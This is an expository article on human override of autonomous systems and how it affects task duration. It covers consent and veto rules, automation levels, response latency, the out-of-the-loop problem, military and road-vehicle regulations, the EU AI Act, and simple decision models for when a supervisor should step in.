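# Human override of autonomous systems and its effect on task duration

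## What a supervisory override is and which durations it affects

In supervisory control, a computer runs a machine or process from moment to moment while a person sets its goals, watches what it does and steps in when something needs changing. Undersea work was an early use, and *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how distant operators and computers could share the work of searching for and recovering objects. Supervisory control now also covers one person watching several drones, a remote worker responding to queries from driverless cars, and a programmer monitoring a software agent (a program that carries out a task of many steps by itself).

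The supervisor is the person who watches the system. An override is any act by which the supervisor stops, replaces or redirects what the system was doing or was about to do. An override takes time and may also save time. Whether it saves more than it takes depends on several durations that are easy to confuse.

Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, describe a computer-controlled manipulator called SUPERMAN, which performs the well-defined subtasks while the operator handles the unpredictable portions of a task. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, list the five roles that Sheridan gave the supervisor as planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the outcome. Overrides are part of intervening, but planning and instructing strongly affect how many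 there will be, since a machine with a bad plan needs more correction. Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, in *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, use the word "intervention" only for unplanned interactions.

### Approving, vetoing, redirecting and taking over

A supervisor can step in in four ways. The cases in the table are made up for illustration.

| Act | Drone | Car | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
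| Approving | The drone displays a new search route and flies it only after the operator accepts. | A car behind a parked lorry sends a question, and a remote worker permits it to cross the centre line. | The agent pauses before deleting a folder, and the user clicks "allow". |
| Vetoing | The drone will turn for home in 30 seconds, and the operator cancels the turn. | The car signals a lane change, and the driver cancels it. | An e-mail will go out in one minute, and the user stops it. |
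| Redirecting | The operator moves the search area to the next valley, and the drone plans its own way there. | A remote worker draws a path around roadworks, and the car drives it. | The user types a correction halfway through, and the agent continues with the new goal. |
| Taking over | The operator flies the drone by joystick. | The driver brakes and steers. | The user halts the agent and edits the file by hand. |

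Approving a plan is not strictly an override, because the plan stays the same, but refusing approval is. Approval matters here because waiting for it takes time. Under a consent rule, the machine acts only after a person approves, so the drone hovers until somebody answers. Under a veto rule, the machine acts unless a person objects within a fixed time, called the veto window, so the drone waits at most that long before continuing, even if nobody looked.

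Remote assistance means redirecting a car from a distance while it keeps driving itself, whereas teleoperation means steering a machine directly from a distance. A redirection may require only one command from the supervisor, but a takeover occupies them until they hand control back.

### Levels of automation

The best-known scale for dividing decisions between a person and a computer has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank. Chen and colleagues print a version adapted from Parasuraman and colleagues (2000). At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves (the consent rule), and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time (the veto rule). At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and informs the person afterwards, as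 necessary at level 7, on request at level 8, and only if its own rules call for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person.

The change from level 5 to level 6 matters most for durations, because every action at level 5 waits until a human answers, while at level 6 the wait has a time limit. From level 7 to level 9, the supervisor learns of an action only after it has happened, so an override can reverse or redirect it but not prevent it. At level 10, the supervisor can no longer override the system.

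Beyond that, the scale is of limited help. One system can operate at several levels at once. A drone may sort camera images entirely by itself and still need approval for each change of route. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, ask why design guidance still relies on a model "of questionable predictive value", and doubt that the existing performance data can support design decisions in complex workplaces. Their doubt seems fair, at least about time. Level 6 does not specify whether a drone's veto window lasts five seconds or five minutes, or how long its operator needs to understand what the drone is about to do.

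### The parts of response latency

Response latency is the time from an event, or from the machine's request for help, to the supervisor's first effective action. It includes the time the supervisor takes to notice that something is wrong, understand the situation, decide what to do, and act. Understanding the situation means knowing where the machine is, what stopped it, and what will happen next, which human-factors researchers call situation awareness. Response latency also includes link latency, the time signals take to travel between machine and supervisor.

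Steinfeld and colleagues divide nearly the same interval into four parts: delivering the request, noticing it, situation awareness and planning, and execution. Delivery time depends on the communication system, while the other times depend on the interface and the task. Steinfeld and colleagues also allow the clock to start either when the robot first requests assistance or when the operator first recognises the problem. The second starting point excludes the time spent noticing. If noticing takes 20 seconds and everything after it takes 40, one experimenter can correctly report a response time of 60 seconds and another 40 seconds for the same event, depending on which starting point they use. Neither figure includes time the robot spent in trouble before it sent a request.

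Link latency does less harm under supervisory control than under teleoperation because the fast feedback loops run on board the machine. A delayed signal slows the supervisor in assigning tasks and checking results, but it does not make the steering unstable. Steinfeld and colleagues distinguish communication delay from system lag, the time a robot spends computing, for instance to plan a collision-free path to a new waypoint. System lag after a command is part of the machine's restart time, not the supervisor's response time, but timing that ends when the wheels turn combines the two.

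Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, divide the work of supervising several robots into four successive steps, which are selecting a robot, acquiring its context, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan in commands. Even the last step is mostly mental work, because many interfaces require control values and the user must translate an intended movement into them. Reducing the effort of one step can also increase the effort of another. Software that picks the next robot brings selection effort close to zero, but Olsen and Goodrich suspect that it may lengthen context acquisition, since the user doesn't know why that robot was chosen.

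### Why people who only monitor are slow to re-engage

All of these parts tend to get longer when the supervisor has been monitoring the system instead of operating it, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave the classic account of it, mainly from process plants with some examples from flight decks.

The operator's ability to notice a fault suffers first. According to vigilance studies cited by Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms therefore have to detect faults, and someone has to notice when the alarm system itself fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so the trend becomes visible only once it is beyond control. Much of the latency has then passed before the operator can see that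 anything is wrong.

Understanding takes longer because an operator in active control carries around a stock of predictions and decisions about the process, and a monitor does not. That stock takes time to build. Operators of manually controlled plants, Bainbridge reports, might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who has to act at once acts on minimal information. (Half an hour is a figure for an industrial process with many interacting variables, and there is no reason to carry it over to a robot stuck in a doorway.)

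Without regular practice, operators become less efficient at retrieving the knowledge they need for decisions, and their manual skills fade, especially fine timing. A formerly skilled operator who takes over may make the process oscillate around its target, wait for feedback after each move, and then be unable to tell whether the feedback shows a fault or their own misjudged correction. The out-of-the-loop problem therefore lengthens the intervention itself as well as the delay before it. Takeovers also tend to happen after something has gone wrong, when the job demands more skill than usual.

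Bainbridge argued that the suitable response depends on how quickly a process fails. Manual shutdown is usable if the process can run safely for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If it fails within a few seconds and without warning, only a reliable automatic response is adequate. For failures at intermediate speeds, thoroughly practised manual responses may give the operator more time.

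*Ironies of Automation* argues from earlier studies and plant practice and reports no latency measurements of its own. Chen and colleagues describe a simulator study by Manzey and colleagues (2008) that offers some experimental support. In that study, an automated aid helped people diagnose faults but was occasionally wrong. About half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and those who had worked with the highest level of automation did worse when they returned to manual control. One proposed remedy is partial automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels in a dynamic control task as a way to keep the operator involved. It is less clear whether this works in general. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that few studies have systematically tested the effect of the degree of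 automation, and that their results are somewhat mixed.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that the problem persisted in case studies despite faster and more reliable machines, though a collection of published cases cannot show how common it is. The blog essay *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to office work in which AI agents do the job and a person monitors them. The analogy is plausible but needs usage data to support it.

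### The time balance of an override

A slow response does not by itself make an override a bad idea. An override adds three durations to a task. Wait time is the time the machine needs attention and has not yet received it. Interaction time is what the supervisor then spends on that machine. Restart time is what the machine needs after the command before it makes progress again. Against these stands the time the machine would have lost if nobody had stepped in:

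time saved = time lost if left alone − (wait time + interaction time + restart time)

Response latency is not a separate term because it overlaps with the first two, and adding it would count the same seconds twice.

Suppose a search robot stops at a pile of rubble. The supervisor takes 20 seconds to notice, 30 seconds to understand the situation and 10 seconds to give a command, and the robot then takes 15 seconds to replan. Wait time is 20 seconds, interaction time is 40 seconds and restart time is 15 seconds, so the robot moves again 75 seconds after it stopped. If the finished command counts as the first effective action, response latency is 60 seconds.

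Suppose an override command reaches a stuck robot after 60 seconds and sends it back to planning, so that the blockage lasts 75 seconds in total. If the robot would otherwise have stayed stuck for 300 seconds, the override saves 225 seconds. If it would have freed itself after 65 seconds, which is called self-recovery, the command interrupts a manoeuvre that was five seconds from success and adds 10 seconds. The override therefore saves time only if the blockage would otherwise have lasted more than 75 seconds.

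The supervisor did the same thing at the same speed in both cases. The cases differ in how long the robot would have stayed stuck without the override, which nobody observes because the override prevents it. Any claim that an override saved time therefore rests on an estimate from comparable runs without intervention, a simulation, or a guess. Much of the disagreement over whether human intervention helps is about the quality of that estimate.

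If a consent rule holds a drone still for 60 seconds and the operator then approves a route that was fine all along, the whole minute is lost, though the rule may still be worth having for safety. Delay loses more time when a machine is moving the wrong way. Olsen and Goodrich mention a robot that closes rapidly on its target while heading into a dead end it will have to back out of. Each second of latency adds about two seconds to the task if the robot backs out at the same speed, and the supervisor may well see the dead end before the robot detects any problem.

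### Fast responses, short missions and work done

A supervisor who responds faster can easily make a mission longer. Suppose one supervisor responds in 10 seconds and intervenes twenty times, with 15 seconds of replanning each time. If the robot would have freed itself after 20 seconds in each case, every override adds 5 seconds, and the mission ends 100 seconds later than it would have. A second supervisor takes 60 seconds to respond but intervenes only twice, in blockages that would each have lasted 300 seconds. With the same replanning time, those two overrides save 450 seconds in total.

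An override may also fail to shorten a mission because something else sets the mission's length. If another drone in the team has ten more minutes to fly, the 225 seconds saved on a stuck drone do not end the mission sooner. Olsen and Goodrich make a related point about a robot that a user guides to a target. The robot's top speed limits the travel time, so most improvements to the interface do not shorten the trip. They give the user more free time, which an experimenter can measure by assigning a second task, such as counting birds along the route.

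The standard measures of intervention each capture a piece of this. Steinfeld and colleagues count interventions per unit of time, their average length, and the ratio of operator time to robot time: five minutes spent entering a plan that lets the robot navigate for an hour gives 1:12. Olsen and Goodrich start from neglect time, how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an accepted level. They define robot attention demand as

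interaction effort ÷ (interaction effort + neglect time)

If effort is counted in minutes, the same robot takes up 5/65 of its operator's attention, or about 8 per cent. The inverse of that fraction is an estimate of fan-out, the number of such robots one person could handle.

Neglect time can be measured in two ways. An experimenter can give the robot random goals and time how long it makes progress alone, or time the gap between a real user's instructions. With the second method, a distrustful user steps in sooner and makes the robot appear less capable than it is, so frequent interventions may reflect either a poor robot or the user's distrust. Slowing the robot down raises its neglect time but also makes the journey longer.

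In *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018) surveyed the field and found no agreed set of benchmark measures. Different authors had used "neglect tolerance", the property that neglect time measures, to mean a drop in performance, idle time, the time needed to catch up or running time without intervention. The survey's list of timing measures includes the mean time between interventions and the mean time to complete one. From these one can calculate the share of a mission spent on interventions, but not how long the machine would have been stuck without them, so the two figures cannot settle whether the interventions were worth making.

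Many missions have a fixed duration, so an override changes the amount of work done instead of the time taken. A drone with 30 minutes of battery lands after 30 minutes whatever its supervisor does, and many experiments stop at a set time. For a search task, Olsen and Goodrich accept either the time needed to find all the targets or the number found in a given time. If the drone finds one target every five minutes on average, an override that saves 225 seconds gives it time to find another three quarters of a target. Converting targets back to minutes is riskier because searchers usually find the easy targets first, so a minute gained near the end of a search yields fewer targets than a minute gained at the start.

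## Override rules in system design, military doctrine and law

The time an override adds to a task depends heavily on what the machine does by default while it has no answer from a person. This default is chosen long before the mission. Designers build some defaults into software, while others exist only as orders to the operator or as law.

### The rules as procedures

| Rule | Who starts it | What happens if the person stays silent | Where the time goes |
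|---|---|---|---|
| Consent rule | The machine proposes an action | The machine does not act | Every action waits for an answer |
| Veto rule with a window | The machine announces an action | It acts when the window closes | Every action waits, up to a limit |
| Veto rule without a window | The machine acts at once | It carries on | Only wrong actions lose time |
| Takeover request with a deadline | The machine asks a person to take control | It makes a safe stop | The machine must foresee trouble early |
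| Safe stop | The machine stops because nobody answered or something failed | It stays stopped | The task waits for a person |
| Refusal | A person gives a command outside a set limit | The machine continues as before | The person has to find another command |

Under a consent rule, a system can avoid delay by requesting approval early enough. Suppose a drone sends its request 40 seconds before it is due to turn. If the operator replies after 25 seconds, the drone turns on time, but if the reply takes 60 seconds, the drone hovers for 20. The delay is the response time minus the lead time, or zero if the lead time is longer. However, the drone has to plan the turn 40 seconds ahead, and the situation may change between the approval and the turn, so the designer also has to decide how long an approval stays valid.

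A veto window limits the wait, and it limits the chance to object by the same amount. If the operator needs 45 seconds to notice an announcement and understand it, a 30-second window gives no protection, and the drone still loses 30 seconds on every correct action unless the operator can accept early. Twenty such actions cost ten minutes. A 60-second window would let the objection arrive in time and double the loss. Silence is also ambiguous. The operator may agree, may be busy with another drone, or may never have received the message. A designer can remove the last possibility by starting the clock only when the operator's screen confirms receipt, but the other two look the same to the machine. (Simulator experiments have compared consent and veto rules directly.)

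Without a veto window, the machine acts immediately and the person can interrupt at any moment, so correct actions are not delayed. If a robot drives the wrong way at one metre per second and its supervisor takes 15 seconds to stop it, it must retrace 15 metres. This arrangement works well when mistakes are rare and reversible, but very poorly for actions such as deleting files or firing a missile.

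A takeover request is a machine's signal for a person to take control, usually because it is approaching something it can't handle. The machine keeps operating until the deadline for the person to take over, so its sensors have to cover the distance it travels before the deadline plus the distance it needs to stop. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that gives its driver 10 seconds, and then needs 50 metres to brake, has to detect the problem at least 250 metres away. If its sensors reach only 150 metres, it has to drive more slowly or give the driver less time. Experiments on takeover times address whether 10 seconds is enough for the driver.

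When the deadline passes, the machine makes a safe stop, which car engineers call reaching a minimal risk condition. A car may pull over, for example. The stop reduces the danger but leaves the task unfinished, so the car still has to wait at the roadside for a person, and robotaxi companies also need procedures for that wait. The safe response depends on the machine. A search robot can stand still for an hour, but a drone has to land before its battery runs out, and a ship in a narrow channel may be in more danger if its engine stops.

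Some rules let the machine block a human command. For instance, Airbus airliners with electronic flight controls limit how steeply a pilot can bank the aircraft in normal operation. The check takes almost no time, but a blocked command delays the task while the person works out why it was blocked and finds one that the machine will carry out. Blocking makes most sense when danger develops faster than a person can react and the limit is easy to measure. If the machine's sensor is wrong, the same rule stops the person from correcting the error.

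### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The best-known military text on these rules is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not define "appropriate" or specify any time in seconds. It also does not cover cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms, such as search drones without weapons.

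The definitions nevertheless contain override rules. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which is a consent rule applied to the choice of target. The operator may select a group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a whole class, such as every aircraft of one model. The weapon can then track the target, choose when to fire and guide itself in, so it may strike some time after the operator consented. Drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, which the directive does not govern, illustrate this delay. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), software takes control of many of them for the last 500 metres of the approach, which takes 20 seconds at an assumed speed of 25 metres per second.

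The directive indirectly limits how long a consent remains valid. A weapon must complete an engagement within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing. The commander therefore sets the time limit for each use.

An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human input once somebody has activated it. Some of these weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning that an operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This definition implies a deadline for the operator's veto but doesn't specify a time. Suppose a defensive gun has misidentified a group of friendly drones and fires at a new one every four seconds. An operator who needs 12 seconds to notice and stop it will do so after about three engagements.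 Whether the gun meets the definition therefore depends on the operator's response time and on whether the damage from three engagements is acceptable.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from this review if they engage only objects, not people, and defend an installation or a crewed platform against attacks that are time-critical or too numerous to handle one by one. In such attacks, waiting for consent would probably defeat the purpose of the weapon. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels against any kind of attack. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

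A consent rule can be built into a weapon or exist only in the operator's orders. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons capable of full autonomy count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A commander could switch such a weapon from a consent rule to a veto rule, or remove the override entirely, without modifying the weapon.

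American military doctrine may be moving from requiring human consent towards relying on a human veto. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. The revision contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is compatible with the revision, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine's passage comes from a chapter on the future. The official's statement therefore reveals little about how the next generation of weapons will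 be controlled.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. The 2023 provisions may therefore change soon. A week after the signing, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the secretary in a letter what would offset the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he warned of friendly fire, civilian harm, and adversaries who might deliberately trigger such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. Such manipulation is relevant to override times because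 an operator has to recognise the deception before stopping the system.

Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 countries pushed for the quick adoption of binding rules on autonomous weapons at a conference in Geneva in November 2026. The United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. Because decisions at the conference required consensus, the countries agreed only to spend two more years on proposals, which may be optional.

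### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes within its lane while the driver remains available to take over. The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021, and the treaty record lists 57 parties (United Nations, 2020).

The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. The car keeps driving while it alerts the driver, and it must intensify the warning within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, which normally brings it to a standstill. The manoeuvre may start no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began, unless a severe failure of the car or the system permits an immediate start. For a predictable event, such as the end of a motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it even if the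 driver does not respond.

Another provision helps reduce the time a driver takes to notice a transition demand, which is part of response latency. An amended text of the regulation from UNECE, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, requires any on-board screen that the driver is using for something other than driving to switch off as soon as the demand begins. The requirement does not cover the driver's own phone.

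Ten seconds is the minimum time the car must wait for the driver to take over, but a driver who takes the wheel after nine seconds may not understand the traffic. The regulation originally allowed automated lane keeping only up to 60 km/h. The amendments summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments* (2022) raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes. They entered into force on 4 January 2023, according to UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). A car covers about 167 metres in ten seconds at 60 km/h and about 361 metres at 130 km/h, so it has to anticipate hazards more than twice as far away to give the driver the same time to respond.

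The driver can also take over by steering or braking without waiting for a request. The regulation makes a limited exception that allows the car to reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. For example, a driver startled by an alarm may jerk the wheel towards the next lane, and the car can respond well before the driver has seen what is there.

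These measures require a driver, so a European Union text on EUR-Lex, the Union's law database, exempts fully automated vehicles from the requirement to monitor whether a driver is available. In those vehicles, a safe stop cannot depend on a driver failing to respond.

### Effective oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while those systems are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure, but the article sets no response time. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

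People may have much more time to reverse a system's output than to stop the system. A recruiter may be able to reverse an AI system's ranking of job applicants days later, provided nobody has sent the rejections, while someone stopping a system that controls a machine may have only seconds. Article 14 uses the same word, "effective", for both and leaves the provider to work out what it requires in each case. For remote biometric identification, such as by face, it generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Under this consent rule, the action waits for both people, so if they check at the same time, the delay depends on the slower one.

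These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety legislation. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### Response times as a design limit

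The American nuclear standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 gives designers minimum time allowances, in minutes, rather than giving operators a deadline. The allowances cover diagnosing an event and carrying out the necessary actions. A designer may count on a human action in the safety analysis only if the plant can wait for at least the full allowance. For example, if the allowance for an action is 15 minutes and the plant would pass a safety limit after 12, the designer has to automate the action, even if a good crew could do it in five. The allowance is deliberately cautious, which fits Bainbridge's advice to match the response to the speed of the failure.

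Designers of autonomous ships use a similar comparison while the ship is under way. They compare the longest time an operator on shore may need to respond with the time left before somebody has to act. If the operator needs at most five minutes and the ship can establish that nothing will require a human decision for the next 20, nobody has to watch it. As the ship nears a busy strait, the available time shrinks, and the ship has to call the operator while at least five minutes remain. If another vessel changes course and leaves only three minutes, the call comes too late and the ship has to manoeuvre on its own. The method does not require a universal time limit, but it does require reliable estimates of both times. Forecasting the traffic is probably harder than estimating the operator's response time.

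### Whether a rule should fix the number of seconds

Regulation 157 specifies times in seconds, and the nuclear standard specifies them in minutes. The ship method sets no time itself but requires the designer to specify one. The directive and Article 14 call for "appropriate" or "effective" human control without giving a time.

The best reason for leaving the time open is that situations vary so much. A crew may have a few seconds to respond to an incoming missile, while the operator of a cargo ship on the open sea may have an hour. Any single number would either rule out missile defence or be meaningless for the ship. The American government relies on this flexibility. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, describes the phrase "appropriate levels" as central to the American position in talks at the United Nations, and thinks changing it would have been very significant.

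A fixed time requirement also applies to only one moment. If an operator chose the wrong target an hour earlier, ten extra seconds before the weapon fires will seldom correct the mistake, whereas better information at the time of selection might have prevented it. Such a requirement is also easy to meet on paper, since a ten-second warning complies even if the driver spends eight of those seconds looking for their glasses.

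Critics reply that open wording leaves too much to whoever applies it. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the directive's phrase recognises the value of human judgement, but regards the 2023 revision as a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities left over from 2012. The Arms Control Association also notes that the revision does not explain the phrase. The directive does require the three senior officials to verify, before a weapon is fielded, that its interface, doctrine and training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgement. But they decide case by case what is enough, and according to DefenseScoop the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review, so an outsider cannot tell whether a two-second chance to stop a weapon would pass.

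There is also reason to expect the time allowed for human override to shrink. The revised targeting doctrine that NDTV describes presents AI as a way to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. That includes the time a human takes to respond, and a rule that sets no minimum response time gives a commander in a hurry no reason to preserve it.

Critics have a stronger case for requiring some measurement than for setting a universal number. A regulator could require each designer to state a number for its own system. The designer would measure how long trained operators take to stop the system and show that the situation allows at least that long. For operator-supervised weapons, the directive nearly does this already, because "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" becomes a testable deadline once someone specifies the damage and how fast it grows.

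A test of how quickly operators can stop a weapon would have to measure slow responses as well as typical ones. If operators take 15 seconds on average, but one in twenty takes more than 40, a design that allows 20 seconds would fail in at least one in twenty emergencies. Operators in a trial also know that something is about to happen, so responses during a quiet night watch may be even slower.

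## Models of when a supervisor should step in

A supervisor with the authority and time to override a machine still has to decide whether an override is worthwhile. In the simplest model, the supervisor weighs the harm from a needless override against the harm from leaving a real failure alone.

### Needless overrides and missed failures

Let C be the time that a needless override wastes, and let M be the extra time the task loses if the supervisor leaves a real failure alone instead of stepping in. If the probability of failure is p, stepping in wastes (1 − p) × C on average, and staying out loses p × M. Stepping in is therefore cheaper when

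p > C ÷ (C + M)

Suppose a needless override wastes 75 seconds and a missed failure loses 600. The supervisor should then step in when the chance of failure is above 75 ÷ 675, or about 11 per cent. At a 10 per cent chance, stepping in wastes 67.5 seconds on average and staying out loses 60, so the supervisor should stay out. At 20 per cent, stepping in wastes 60 seconds and staying out loses 120, so the supervisor should step in.

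A supervisor who follows this rule will make many needless overrides. When the chance of failure is only just above the threshold, about eight overrides in nine are needless, but the other one saves ten minutes. A log with many needless overrides is therefore weak evidence of poor judgement.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives an equivalent rule for a software agent that can either act or hand the decision to a person. The threshold is the time the person spends on a handover, counted whether or not the handover was needed, divided by the total time lost to an error. With 75 seconds for a handover and 675 for an error, the threshold is again 0.11.

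The supervisor has to infer the probability of failure from evidence, such as an alarm or an odd movement on the screen. Signal detection theory describes such decisions. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of a commuter who looks out of the window and chooses between driving and cycling. Driving on a dry day is a false alarm, and cycling in the rain is a miss. The theory separates how well the evidence distinguishes the two cases from how much evidence a person demands before acting. A better camera can help a supervisor avoid both kinds of error, but demanding less evidence reduces misses and increases false alarms.

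Whether a supervisor should step in also depends on how common failures are. Suppose an alarm sounds in 90 per cent of failures and in 10 per cent of normal checks. If 20 checks in 1,000 involve a failure, the alarm sounds in 18 of them and in 98 normal checks. The chance of failure after an alarm is then about 16 per cent, and the supervisor should step in. If only 10 checks in 1,000 involve a failure, the chance falls to about 8 per cent, and the supervisor should ignore the alarm.

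Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, use this kind of calculation to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The method requires each one's miss rate and false-alarm rate, the losses from wrong decisions, the benefits of right ones, and the prior probability of failure. Suppose a person misses 20 per cent of failures and raises false alarms in 2 per cent of normal checks, while a machine misses 5 per cent and raises false alarms in 10 per cent. With the time losses above and 20 failures per 1,000 checks, the person's errors lose 3,870 seconds and the machine's lose 7,950. With 100 failures per 1,000 checks, the person's errors lose 13,350 seconds and the machine's lose 9,750. The machine's fewer misses outweigh its extra false alarms only when failures are fairly common.

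### How long to wait for self-recovery

A supervisor can also wait to see whether the machine frees itself. Suppose that 80 per cent of a robot's stalls are temporary and clear after 15 seconds on average, while the rest are permanent, and that an intervention takes 40 seconds whenever it begins. Suppose too that the durations of the temporary stalls follow an exponential distribution, so each has about a 1 in 15 chance of clearing in the next second, however long it has lasted.

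Waiting one more second adds one second to the task, but it avoids the 40-second intervention if the stall clears in that second. Waiting therefore reduces the expected task duration as long as the chance of self-recovery per second exceeds 1/40.

At the start of a stall, that chance is 0.8 × 1/15, or about 0.053, roughly twice what is needed. It then falls, because a stall that continues is increasingly likely to be permanent. After t seconds, the probability that the stall is temporary is

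0.8e^(−t/15) ÷ (0.8e^(−t/15) + 0.2)

The chance per second of self-recovery is the probability that the stall is temporary multiplied by 1/15. It equals 1/40 when that probability has fallen to 15/40, or 0.375. This happens when e^(−t/15) = 0.15, so t = 15 × ln(1/0.15), or about 28 seconds.

A temporary stall lasts an average of 12.75 seconds before it clears or the supervisor steps in. Fifteen per cent of temporary stalls outlast the wait and need the 40-second intervention. This adds 6 seconds to the average loss, bringing it to 18.75 seconds. A permanent stall loses the full 28.5-second wait plus the 40-second intervention, or 68.5 seconds. Since 80 per cent of stalls are temporary and 20 per cent are permanent, the expected loss per stall is 0.8 × 18.75 + 0.2 × 68.5, or 28.7 seconds.

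| Supervisor steps in after | Average loss per stall | Share of stalls that need an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40.0 s | 100% |
| 20 s | 29.3 s | 41% |
| 28 s | 28.7 s | 32% |
| 40 s | 29.4 s | 26% |
| 60 s | 32.4 s | 21% |

Any wait between 20 and 40 seconds costs less than a second more than the best one, so the supervisor does not need to time it precisely. A supervisor who takes 25 seconds to notice the stall has lost almost nothing by being slow. (Experiments with robot swarms have also found cases in which a later command works better.)

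The result depends more heavily on the share of stalls that are temporary. If only half are, the best wait falls to about 8 seconds, and if fewer than 37.5 per cent are, the supervisor should step in at once. Stepping in at once is also best if the time lost to an intervention is less than about 19 seconds. The model assumes that waiting does no damage, which would be wrong for a robot sinking into mud. It also ignores other machines that may need the same supervisor, and including them would increase the time lost to an intervention.

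*When Should AI Agents Ask? (2026)* makes a similar comparison for a software agent that can either search for information or ask a person. Another search is worthwhile if its chance of success, multiplied by the combined cost of the answer and the expected wait for the person, exceeds the cost of searching. In the model's example, the agent should ask at once if submitting a question costs up to 1.5 units, after one failed search if it costs 3, after three if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60. The agent can also keep searching after asking, while the person is unavailable. A stalled robot could likewise keep trying to free itself while its request is pending, which would reduce the cost of asking early.

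### When too little time remains for a person to decide

Some emergencies leave no time to wait for more evidence. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) point out that Sheridan and Parasuraman's analysis considers only the accuracy of a decision. They contrast it with work by Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba, which also considers how much time the person or the system has to act.

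Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives the example of an aircraft whose engine fails during its take-off run. The pilot should abandon the take-off if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and continue if it has reached V1. This speed varies with factors such as the aircraft's weight. The pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to stop, and pull back the throttles. If an aircraft gains 2 metres per second every second, a pilot who needs two seconds cannot begin to stop before V1 when the alert comes less than 4 metres per second below it.

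In Inagaki's model, an engine alert may be false. The pilot may hesitate, or may misread the situation because a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. The loss from a wrong or late decision varies with the situation. Inagaki compares the expected loss after an alert when the pilot decides with the expected loss when the computer decides.

When the aircraft is far below V1, the pilot should have authority. When it is almost at V1, the computer should have authority if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between these speeds, the better choice depends on the circumstances. Hesitation near V1 can be dangerous because stopping may be right when the alert sounds but too late a second later, when too little runway remains. Inagaki noted in 2000 that inappropriate attempts to stop led to overrun accidents every year.

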